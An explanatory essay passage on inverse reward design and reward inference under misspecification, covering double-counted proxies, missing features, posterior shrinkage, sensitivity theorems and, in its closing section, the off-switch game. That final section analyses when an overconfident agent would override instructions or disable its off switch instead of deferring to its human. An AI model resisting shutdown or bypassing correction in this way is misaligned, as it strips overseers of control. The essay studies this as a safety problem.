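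More proxies don't help either. Suppose many designers all want to avoid lava but never had it on their maps. The two proxies behave identically on those maps, so under the IRD formula each designer is equally likely to write either. The agent, which still assumes the designers tested on lava, compares this even split with what each hypothesis predicts. At β = 1 the divergence is 0.12 for A and 0.86 for B, so the posterior moves toward A. After ten proxies, five of each kind, the odds in favour of A are about 1,560 to one.

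The two proxies differ by only one point of true reward under A, compared with three under B, so A predicts a split closer to even. The agent favors A because of that prediction, not because of what the designers want.

### Counting the same mistake twice

Several proxies from one designer should be more informative than one. The method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, which collects one proxy per training environment, multiplies their likelihoods:

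P(w | proxy₁, …, proxyₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w) × … × P(proxyₙ | w)

Multiplying the proxies' likelihoods is right only if the proxies are independent given the true reward, which the paper calls a reasonable simplifying assumption. The assumption fails if Alice never thought about lava, or if she copied her settings from one environment to the next.

In the lava example, suppose Alice writes two proxies that both ignore lava. If the agent treats them as independent, the probability of B falls from 0.061 to 0.004 at β = 1, and the chance that 100 samples include B falls from 99.8% to 34%. A third such proxy lowers that chance to 2.7%. But if Alice simply copied her treatment of lava from the first proxy, the later proxies add no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 0.061.

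The truth may well lie in between, but even a small chance of copying makes a large difference. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she copied her treatment of lava, the probability of B after two proxies should be 0.012, three times the result of the independent calculation. With an even chance of copying, it should be 0.038.

The method did well in its own tests. Thirty people wrote rewards for a grid world with five training environments, and 60 people tuned four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a table and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them at once, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

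But these tests could hardly reveal the harm from shared mistakes. The researchers showed participants the route the robot should take and asked them to adjust sliders until it took that route. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, so they couldn't forget something like lava. The paper acknowledges this limitation and explains that showing the route kept people's differing ideas of success out of the results. The robot also planned with the average of the posterior. Overconfidence has little effect on such a planner as long as the average is about right, so the experiments show little about whether the posterior was too narrow.

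The researchers also applied the inference to the single reward that people designed for all five environments. They multiplied in the likelihood once per environment, as though the designer had chosen that reward five times. A reward that works in five environments is better evidence than one that works in a single environment, and the inference did improve the robot's performance. But if the designer overlooked something when making that one choice, the inference would count that error five times too. Mindermann and colleagues run the same risk when they update the posterior after each answer from one designer.

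Biologists have considered whether double counting explains their overconfident trees. Neighbouring DNA positions that evolve together carry less information than independent ones, so a model that treats them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause, because it should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes, where positions constrain each other, but noncoding regions give the more extreme results.

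In reward inference, the two causes can compound each other. The wrong belief about lava tests determines which hypothesis gains, and the independence assumption multiplies that gain with every proxy. Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1, would correct some of the double counting, but the agent would still favor A.

### Telling honest ambiguity from misplaced certainty

An agent that knows Alice's maps had no lava gives equal probability to A and B. Its designer model is right, and its posterior is wide because the evidence can't separate the two hypotheses. Acting cautiously works well in this case, and so does asking Alice. If the designer model is misspecified, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward, and the agent then sees no reason to be cautious or to ask.

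*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally separates the two problems. It calls an assumed model of the person robust to a particular error if an agent using that model is still guaranteed to learn a reward equivalent to the true one.

In practice, misspecification can be the more serious problem. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and inferred their rewards using both the correct model of each irrationality and the standard model of a nearly rational person (β = 10). Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the type of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person can see only one of two rewards and walks to it. The standard model assumes that she saw both, so the agent infers that the other reward can't be much better. An agent with the correct model of her short-sightedness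 would stay unsure about the reward she never saw.

The width of an agent's posterior doesn't reliably show which problem it has. Freedman and colleagues compared the entropy of the robot's posterior, as a measure of spread, with what it would have been if the robot had known the person's real options. When the robot's list left out real options, the posterior was too narrow by 0.256 on average. When the list added options the person lacked but she could still choose the best one, the posterior was too wide by the same amount. The overconfident robots lost very little on average, while the robot that misread the person with the goal bias did much worse, though its posterior was too wide by 0.614.

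Scientists tend to treat a bad fit as a reason for doubt. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the standard model of particle physics, which mispredicts the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. More measurements of the same kind would not make physicists more confident in any version of that model, but the ordinary posterior concentrates further as such data accumulate. The paper proposes a different posterior, which is the *mixture* of hypotheses that best predicts the data and narrows to a single hypothesis only when that hypothesis is enough.

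Comparing the two kinds of posterior can expose a wrong model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tried this on a simulated seismic survey. The two posteriors were almost identical when the statistical model had the sensors in the right places and clearly different when it had them in the wrong places. In the second case, the ordinary posterior was overconfident about the ground near the sensors but wider than the alternative in the central region. A mistake about Alice's training maps is similar, because there too the model is wrong about the conditions that produced the data.

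In the lava example, such a comparison would work only if the designers' proxies varied. If half the proxies ignored lava and half penalised it, the predictive posterior at β = 1 would settle at about 66% for A and 34% for B, while the ordinary posterior would become certain of A. The gap would show that something was wrong. But designers who never think about lava will probably leave it out every time. Hypothesis A alone then predicts the proxies better than any mixture with B, so both posteriors become certain that lava is harmless.

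## When the true objective is not among the hypotheses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in 2017 that inverse reward design (IRD) can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward, or to something reasonably close to it. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's prior probability by a likelihood, so a reward that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The same is true of a reward left out of the agent's hypotheses.

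The paper's imagined robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. In the drawings, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and on a screen pure yellow is full red plus full green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colour values, the target's reward must equal grass's reward plus lava's. Suppose Alice wants +1 for the target and −0.2 for grass. Every candidate reward function that matches her wishes for those two terrains must then give lava +1.2, which makes it more attractive than the target. Risk-averse planning doesn't help, because these candidates all give lava the same reward.

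### Mud and grass

A missing feature can also mislead the agent without any sign of the problem in the evidence. Suppose Alice dislikes mud and doesn't care about grass. Her reward function subtracts 1 for each muddy cell the robot crosses and 0.1 for every cell it crosses, muddy or not. The robot can detect grass but not mud, so it can't tell bare mud from dirt. She tests it on ten maps, each with a shortcut over four muddy cells and a detour over ten cells of dry dirt. On nine maps grass covers the mud, and on the tenth the mud is bare.

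Her software also recognises only grass, so she can write a proxy that penalises grass or one that just counts steps. The grass proxy keeps the robot out of the mud on nine maps, which makes it worth 3.06 more to her per map than the step-counting proxy. At β = 1, she writes the grass proxy with probability 0.955.

The agent considers two possible true rewards: each grass cell subtracts 1 from the reward, or grass has no effect on it. It assigns this proxy a probability of 0.955 under the first and 0.368 under the second. One such proxy raises the agent's probability that Alice dislikes grass from 50% to 72%, and five independent ones would raise it to 99%.

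Then someone deploys the robot where the lawns are dry and the mud is bare:

| Route | Value to Alice | Value if grass costs 1 | Value if grass costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cells, four of them clean grass | −0.6 | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| Eight cells, four of them bare mud | −4.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Twelve cells of dry dirt | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The robot goes through the mud to avoid the clean grass, whether it plans for the average or the worst case, because neither of its hypotheses gives it a reason to avoid the mud.

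The agent has the correct β, training maps and list of proxies. On those maps, the hypothesis "grass costs 1" predicts Alice's choice exactly as well as the true objective does, so more proxies of this kind would never expose the error.

The robot with two sensors in the 2017 experiment could hedge between them because its hypothesis space included rewards based on either one. A mud sensor would let the agent hedge here too. If the agent also considers that mud might carry a penalty of 1, and starts with equal odds on all three rewards, then after five proxies it assigns a probability of 49.8% to a grass penalty, 49.8% to a mud penalty and 0.4% to neither. Both short routes now look risky, so it takes the dry dirt. Alice would have preferred the lawn, but she loses 0.6 instead of 4.2.

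In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem with a real robot arm. In their example, the arm carries a cup past a person, who pushes it away from her body. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push incidentally changes the cup's height, so the robot learns to carry the cup closer to the table. The paper attributes this error to Bayesian methods comparing the hypotheses with one another without checking whether any of them is correct.

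Twelve people then corrected the arm in a user study. When the corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, a robot that learned from every push strayed significantly further from the behaviour they wanted than one that discounted pushes its features explained poorly. When the robot had the feature, the two robots did equally well.

This remedy relies on the human's input looking odd. A push has a direction and a force, so the robot can work out that someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed differently. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a similar case, where a demonstration that depends on a missing feature leaves the posterior spread over all the candidates at the lowest values of β. Alice's choice between two proxies carries far less information, and the wrong hypothesis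 explains it perfectly.

### The price of a larger space

Giving the agent more features and more complicated rewards would have worked in the mud example, but it has drawbacks.

Computation is one limit on how many candidate rewards inverse reward design (IRD) can consider, because it requires planning for each one. If each feature can have five possible weights, ten features give about ten million candidates and twenty give about 95 trillion. An agent can sample candidates instead of listing them all, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called planning a bottleneck even in their small grid worlds.

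The prior also matters more. Alice's proxies can't distinguish a dislike of grass from a dislike of mud, so the odds between the two stay at their prior value. If the agent started out believing that a dislike of grass was 100 times more likely, it will still believe that after a thousand proxies. Adding features creates more hypotheses that the proxies can't distinguish.

Extra features can also acquire spurious weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated an arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee across a cluttered surface. Four features mattered in each scene, and four were distractors such as a banana or a soup can. Ten demonstrations gave the distractors spurious weights, and a robot that started from those beliefs would use its first questions to correct them. The researchers therefore pushed the weights of irrelevant features towards zero and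 discarded what the robot had learned about features the person had taught badly. With few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. But a language model decides which features are irrelevant, and if it lists mud among them, the robot again gives almost no prior probability to mud mattering.

A larger hypothesis space also makes a robot that plans for the worst case more cautious. Suppose the space includes features that never occurred in training, and each independently has a 10% chance of appearing on any given route. With five such features, 41% of routes contain at least one, and with twenty, 88% do. The robot would then treat most routes as risky.

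A hypothesis space that allowed a separate value for every cell would contain the true reward, but the agent could then learn nothing about one lawn from Alice's feelings about another. The agent can generalise from her training maps only because its hypothesis space excludes some rewards.

### What a shrinking posterior shows

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian reward inference to language models, where the features number in the thousands. In *The Alignment Auditor*, published at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, they tried to recover a model's training objective from the text it produces. They started with a known objective, training a language model to score low on a toxicity classifier. They then collected continuations of about 20 tokens (word fragments) from both the trained model and the original, using the same prompts.

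The inference uses only these pairs of texts. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers with which the language model represents a text internally, and that the trained model's text is preferred with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp( −α × θ·Δφ ))

Here θ stands for the weights, Δφ for the difference between the two texts' features, and α for a fixed scale. The researchers approximate the posterior with a bell curve with a separate width for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

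With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs. When the researchers retrained the original model with the inferred rewards, those from the second round onwards cut toxicity about as much as the real classifier did. The first-round reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by having almost no content. On a second task, judging helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the preferred text higher in 72.5% of pairs with the small model and 72.9% with one about eight times larger.

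Bou and colleagues measure progress mainly by how much the posterior shrinks, using its log-determinant, which for this bell curve is the sum of the logarithms of the squared widths. It was −196 when they ran the inference in a single round and −897 with five rounds. The posterior's volume was therefore about 10¹⁵² times smaller with five rounds, but across the 2,048 numbers in this model's representations, that makes each weight's range only about 16% narrower. Accuracy on pairs fell from 76.0% to 75.2%, while the reward's ability to separate toxic from non-toxic single texts improved from 0.80 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data came in one batch or five, so if both runs used the same pairs, the extra shrinkage came from the approximation.

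The paper treats shrinkage as evidence that the data are pinning down the reward, and proposes that an expanding posterior would flag conflicts or misspecification. But this model leaves almost no room for the posterior to expand. For the best-fitting bell curve, the width σ of each weight follows

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ²(old) + α² × Σ average[ p(1−p) ] × (Δφ)²

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round and Δφ is the difference in that weight's feature. No term in the sum can be negative, so σ can't grow unless the fitting procedure stops short of the best curve. The posterior would shrink even if a coin toss had decided which text in each pair counted as the trained model's.

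A narrow posterior therefore means that the agent has nearly settled on one weighted sum of these features, but the features may still leave out what matters. The paper calls its linear rewards restrictive and notes that weak features can hide the structure of a task.

Its other warning signal, uncertainty about a text's reward, has a similar limit. This uncertainty rose almost in step with the text's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989), and it was good at picking out texts with irrelevant keywords planted in their prompts. When the reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, uncertainty grows almost automatically as feature values become more unusual. That helps with unfamiliar inputs, but a robot without a mud sensor would register bare mud as ordinary dirt, so its uncertainty would not rise.

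Retraining is the more convincing test because it checks what the inferred reward does when a model optimises it. The researchers could run this test because they had chosen the true reward and could compare the results. An agent inferring what Alice wants can't make that comparison, because it doesn't know the true reward.

### When no reward function fits the person

A larger hypothesis space still contains only reward functions, and Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that people have one. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, no single scale ranks every outcome, and the machine in an assistance game, which tries to learn a reward that only the human knows, is estimating something that doesn't exist. Spizzirri grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better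 than other methods. But an agent that is unsure which utility function a person has may still assign zero probability to her having none.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that reward functions can't easily express wishes that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, because the same act can be right or wrong depending on what someone said last week. A feature that records whether anyone made a promise could fix that, but better features can't help when values have no common measure.

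Suppose Alice can't rank two routes, one that spares the wildflowers and one that delivers her parcel sooner, so she picks each half the time. Someone then shortens the flower route slightly. She picks the improved flower route over the old one 95% of the time, but still picks it over the fast route only half the time. No reward function can produce these choices, because it would have to give the old and improved flower routes equal rewards to match her even splits against the fast route, and different rewards to match her 95% preference for the improved one.

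An agent using the exponential rule would settle on a compromise. Given equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best fit predicts that she picks the improved flower route over the old one 79% of the time and over the fast route 66% of the time. With more data, the agent would become more certain that she has a two-to-one preference for the improved route over the fast one, when she has no such preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the general point that preference data can't reveal a person's values where she has no preference. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing a fully rational person to choose between options she can't compare can make her look less than rational. In IRD, that would show up as a low β.

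Supporters of assistance games can reply that the human's payoff doesn't have to be a single number. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proposes a list of numbers, one for each value. The agent could reject any route that is worse than another on every value, and ask about the rest. Spizzirri answers that it must still pick one of the remaining routes, which takes hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time. This seems too strong as an objection to machines in particular, since Alice has to pick a route too, and if she really can't rank two of them, an arbitrary choice does her little harm. The more serious risk is that the agent mistakes her lack of a preference for a preference it hasn't discovered yet, and keeps asking.

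Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, widen the hypothesis space further. In their version of an assistance game, the human's goals are sentences, and the set of goals changes during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The framework allows constraints as well as goals, but its payoff is the number of goals satisfied, so they are all weighted equally on a single scale.

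The agent still needs the right sentence to be among its candidates. Ma and colleagues tested this on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates were certain to include the right answer, their method of comparing candidates in pairs found it every time. When the candidates were generated from the question alone, without that guarantee, the method was right 33% of the time, about the same as language models that answered without a list of candidates.

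## How far a small modelling error can throw off the inferred reward

So far, the agent's wrong beliefs about Alice have mostly been large, such as believing she tested on lava when she never saw any. A carefully built agent might have a nearly correct model of her. Researchers have studied whether a nearly correct model is good enough for inferring the reward, but mostly with people who demonstrate a task rather than people who write rewards.

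These results are relevant to IRD because its approximate formula treats Alice's proxy as β identical demonstrations. The calculation is then inverse reinforcement learning, so the agent is subject to that method's weaknesses.

The connection between demonstrations and proxy rewards is looser in other respects. A demonstrator acts many times, a little differently each time, whereas a proxy gives the agent one route, repeated. Demonstrators make mistakes in carrying out an action, while designers misjudge what an optimiser will do with the proxy reward. The exact IRD formula also compares proxies rather than routes, so the theorems about demonstrations apply to it only by analogy.

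### A tiny error in the worst place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether an almost correct model of a person guarantees that the inferred reward is almost correct. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

A small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved this for any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit of the model in every situation and whose most probable actions are the observed ones, but whose true reward is far from the one the agent infers. The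 squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest that the hypothesis space allows.

In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ × (1−a)^(1−θ), which is highest when a = θ. The agent assumes that she picks each number with probability proportional to exp(reward). This model is exactly right unless her θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval.

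Suppose the interval lies at 0.99 and is a trillionth wide. She picks a number in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence between her behaviour and the model is only 0.012, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 42% of the time. But if the agent sees her pick 0.99, it infers that θ is close to 1, meaning she likes large numbers. Only someone who likes small numbers has this quirk, so an agent with the correct model would infer that θ is near 0.

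Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the observed action and not similar ones. It also has to depend on what the person wants. Designers probably favour round numbers, for instance, but a designer who types −0.2 instead of −0.1987 does so whatever her true reward is, so the habit hardly affects the comparison between hypotheses.

IRD does remove the protection of a large sample, though. Among thousands of choices, the ordinary ones would outweigh the odd one at 0.99. On its own, that choice favours θ near 1 over θ near 0 by less than three to one. An agent that counts a single choice as β demonstrations raises those odds to the power β, so at β = 10 they are about 18,000 to one.

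### When a better model does give a better reward

Hong and colleagues also found a condition, strong log-concavity, under which improving the model is sure to help. It requires the graph of an action's log probability against the reward parameters to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The condition fails in their counterexample, a small grid in which "up" is the best first move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

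Under this condition, the error in the inferred reward has a limit:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the divergence between the person and the model at her true reward, averaged over the situations she gets into.

With plenty of data, the agent picks the reward whose predictions come closest to the designer's behaviour. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d away from that reward raises the divergence by at least c × d²/2. The divergence at the true reward is D, so if the true reward is a distance d away, c × d²/2 can't exceed D.

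The paper requires the condition of both the person and the model, but this argument uses it only for the model. That helps IRD, because its formula never curves upwards when the reward is a weighted sum of features, whatever real designers are like. But c can be very small. In the choice between the grass shortcut and the dirt detour, with β = 1 and possible grass weights from 0 to −3, c is about 0.015. If Alice strongly dislikes grass, she writes the detour proxy almost every time, so her choice hardly reveals how strong the dislike is. A divergence of 0.013 then allows the grass weight to be wrong by 1.3. No training map tests the lava weight, so c is zero for it and the argument puts no limit on the error.

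Given enough data, a small error about the training maps can therefore do as much damage as a large one. The designers in the earlier example want to avoid lava, but their maps never contained it, so they write each of the two proxies half the time. Suppose the agent now believes that only a fraction q of the maps contained lava, and scores the proxies on those maps as before. The table gives the probability that the agent assigns to the truth that lava is bad, starting from even odds at β = 1.

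| Share of maps the agent thinks had lava | After 10 proxies | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10% | 47.5% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 0.005% |

A smaller error makes the agent converge more slowly, but to the same inferred reward. This is consistent with the bound, because D and c both shrink in proportion to q², so their ratio stays the same. No designer writes 100,000 proxies, so in practice a small error would be fairly harmless at β = 1. But the result depends only on β multiplied by q, so a 1% error at β = 100 is as harmful as the 100% error at β = 1.

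Hong and colleagues used simulations to test how error in the human model relates to error in the inferred reward. In a grid of 8 by 4 cells, a robot can head for a goal worth 3, stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, or get stuck in lava, and 30% of its moves go in the wrong direction. An agent inferred the goal's value from the behaviour of simulated people who underestimated the chance of a wrong move or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent inferred the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations of pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In each case, a small divergence in the human model went with a small reward error, and the reward error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

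They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. The researchers gave the agent a blend of a near-optimal pilot and this imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the share of the imitation rose. The paper reports the results as graphs without printed values, and none shows a sudden jump.

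These experiments are encouraging, but they tested an easy case. The agent had only one unknown number to infer, so there was no untested feature like lava and there were no rival features like mud and grass. The blended model also moved straight towards the real players, which a developer trying to improve a model can't guarantee.

The theory is much less reassuring about specific biases. For people who are wrong about how their environment works, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the false belief multiplied by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later relative to one now. With the grid's five actions, largest reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. The bound therefore allows a divergence of up to 750 for a false belief of size 0.01, so it rules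 out almost nothing.

### Which wrong models still rank behaviour correctly

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) takes a stricter approach. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a behavioural model turns any reward function into a policy. The agent sees the person's full policy and picks a reward that would produce it under the assumed model. The model counts as robust to an error only if it still leads the agent to a reward equivalent to the true one, pins down the reward well enough when the model is correct, and can explain every policy the person might show.

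Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards can share the same best policies or, more demandingly, rank all policies in the same order. They compared the three models that researchers use most:

| Assumed model | How the person acts | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None | None |
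| Maximal causal entropy | Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, with no simple description | Wrong size of the bonus |
| Boltzmann | Takes better actions exponentially more often | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong β |

The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of misspecification and the optimality model the least. IRD's designer model is a Boltzmann model over proxies, so by analogy IRD should at least identify the best behaviour if the proxy the designer is most likely to choose is the best one. Even this condition may fail for the people who wrote rewards for the hunger-and-thirst game, because most of them made the same mistake.

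The tolerance for a wrong β is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating β is dangerous, because Skalse and Abate assume that the agent knows exactly how often the person does each thing. Suppose it knows that Alice writes the detour proxy 83% of the time. At β = 1, the detour is worth 1.6 more to her. If the agent wrongly assumes β = 2, it infers a difference of 0.8. All differences shrink by half, so the ranking stays the same. An agent that has seen only one proxy doesn't know the 83%, so it has to guess how far to trust what it saw, and that guess depends on β.

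None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the dynamics (what each action leads to). In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slight error in either would leave the inferred reward nearly right, but they left the question for later work.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the agent inferring the reward has the discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong, none of the three standard behavioural models (optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy) can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

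The construction for the discount factor needs only three places: a gate, a shed and a target. From the gate, Alice can go straight to the target or pass by the shed. She discounts by 0.98 per step, but the agent believes she discounts by 0.99. Going straight is worth 1 to her, and each leg of the other route is worth 0.

Now take any number x. Add 0.99 × x to the reward for walking from the gate to the shed, and subtract x from the reward for walking on to the target. To an agent that discounts by 0.99, the two changes cancel. With x = 200:

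| Reward function | Straight | Gate to shed | Shed to target | Shed route, discounting by 0.99 | Shed route, discounting by 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 198 | −200 | 0 | 2 |

The agent believes that Alice would behave identically under the two rewards, so it can't tell them apart however long it watches her. If it infers the rival reward, it will rank the shed route higher at Alice's real discount factor, the opposite of what she wants. If the error in the discount factor were ten times smaller, the same construction would work with an x ten times larger.

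An agent that keeps its wrong discount factor and plans on the same map will still go straight, because the error in its planning cancels the error in its inference. The inference error causes harm when an engineer corrects the discount factor, or when the agent reaches a map where it can collect the 198 without later losing the 200. A new map is risky even with a perfect model, because demonstrations under one set of dynamics never determine what the reward implies under all others.

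Errors about dynamics work similarly. Suppose Alice walks on ice, where an attempt to step right carries her right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives +1 for each of the three outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1 per attempt, so she acts the same under either. On firm ground, where every step goes where she intends, the first reward gives her +1 for stepping right and the second gives her −1.

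Skalse and Abate also proved that, in every model where behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, small changes in observed behaviour can be as harmful as small errors in these parameters. Two people with opposite but very faint preferences both act almost at random, so a slight change in the data can make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as the largest possible error because it ignores how strong preferences are, although someone that close to indifferent would lose little from the mistake.

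### How likely the worst cases are

Much of the disagreement between these papers is about which reward functions the agent should consider. The rival reward function needed rewards of around 200 to disguise a stake of 1. If the agent considers only rewards between −5 and 5 for each leg, as in the first lava example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the value of the shed route by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true one. They call their analysis essentially a worst case, because a model fails if it badly confuses even one pair of rewards, and suggest a probabilistic version for cases where some rewards are much more likely than others.

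Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which rules out pairs like Alice's reward and its rival. Skalse and Abate object that this rarely holds in practice. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between reward parameters, because doubling every weight moves a reward a long way without changing any decision, while two tiny, opposite rewards are very close together. The 2022 paper lists both as limitations. The objections weaken its guarantee but don't contradict it, since the two sets of theorems rest on different assumptions.

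IRD's exact formula uses a bounded and usually short list of hypotheses, which excludes rivals that assign enormous rewards. But IRD is meant to handle features that never varied in training, and those are exactly the features for which no unique best reward exists.

Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, discussed both sides of it in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. She warned that a tiny error in just the right place can have a catastrophic effect on the learned reward. She also said that the log-concavity condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost", and concluded that better models of people are likely to lead to better reward models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly cites the simulations in *Human irrationality* as evidence that reward errors fall as the behavioural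 model improves.

Recent theoretical work covers more settings in which small modelling errors cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't see the full state of its environment and has only an approximate model of how it changes. The bias in the inferred reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs, so cutting that error to a quarter roughly halves the bias. The method penalises large reward weights, as the shed example would require.

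In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), the learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. Watching the same expert under different dynamics can separate rewards that look identical under one. The paper also analyses an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, or more or less random than the learner assumes. With enough demonstrations, the learned reward does about as well as the expert, but more demonstrations cannot remove the loss caused by the expert's mistakes. With fewer demonstrations, the proven upper bound on the loss is about 16 times the expert's loss, plus an estimation error that shrinks as data accumulate.

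This result is much more reassuring than the 2024 theorems, but it covers only very slight mistakes. It requires a single nearby reward to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. That excludes many systematic errors, since a short-sighted person can seem to want one thing on one map and something else on another. The proof also requires the reward to be closer when the task is longer. With the 100-step tasks and other settings of the paper's experiments, the expert's reward weights could be off by only about five millionths, where the full weight vector has length at most 1. The true tolerance may well be larger, but the experiments don't measure it because they all used an expert who made no such mistake.

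## When the agent's inference overrides an explicit instruction

An agent that has inferred the wrong reward may still do little harm if people can correct it. But an IRD agent can treat an instruction as evidence about the true reward, just as it treats the proxy reward. It updates its beliefs and then does whatever seems best under them, which may not be what it was told to do.

### The off-switch game

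*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the hopeful version of this idea. A robot's only aim is to do what is best for Alice, but it doesn't know what its plan is worth to her. It can go ahead without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for Alice to allow it or switch the robot off.

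Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth +1 to Alice and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.4 on average. If Alice always makes the right call, waiting is worth 0.8, because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

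But people make mistakes, and a robot has to allow for them. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. With the same stakes of +1 and −2, the next table shows how often Alice can be wrong before the robot would choose not to ask her.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of going ahead without asking | Highest error rate at which it still waits for Alice |
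|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.9997 | 0.02% |

The paper gives a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how sharply Alice's chance of allowing a plan rises as the plan gets better, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, and the second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The first term disappears as σ² approaches zero, so a robot that is certain of the plan's value will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

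The robot's confidence has this effect even when the robot is wrong. In the earlier lava example, an agent with a wrong idea of Alice's training maps put the probability that lava was bad at 0.013%. With the stakes in the table, it would bypass her if it thought she erred in more than about one in 4,000 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and leave the effects of misspecification for later work.

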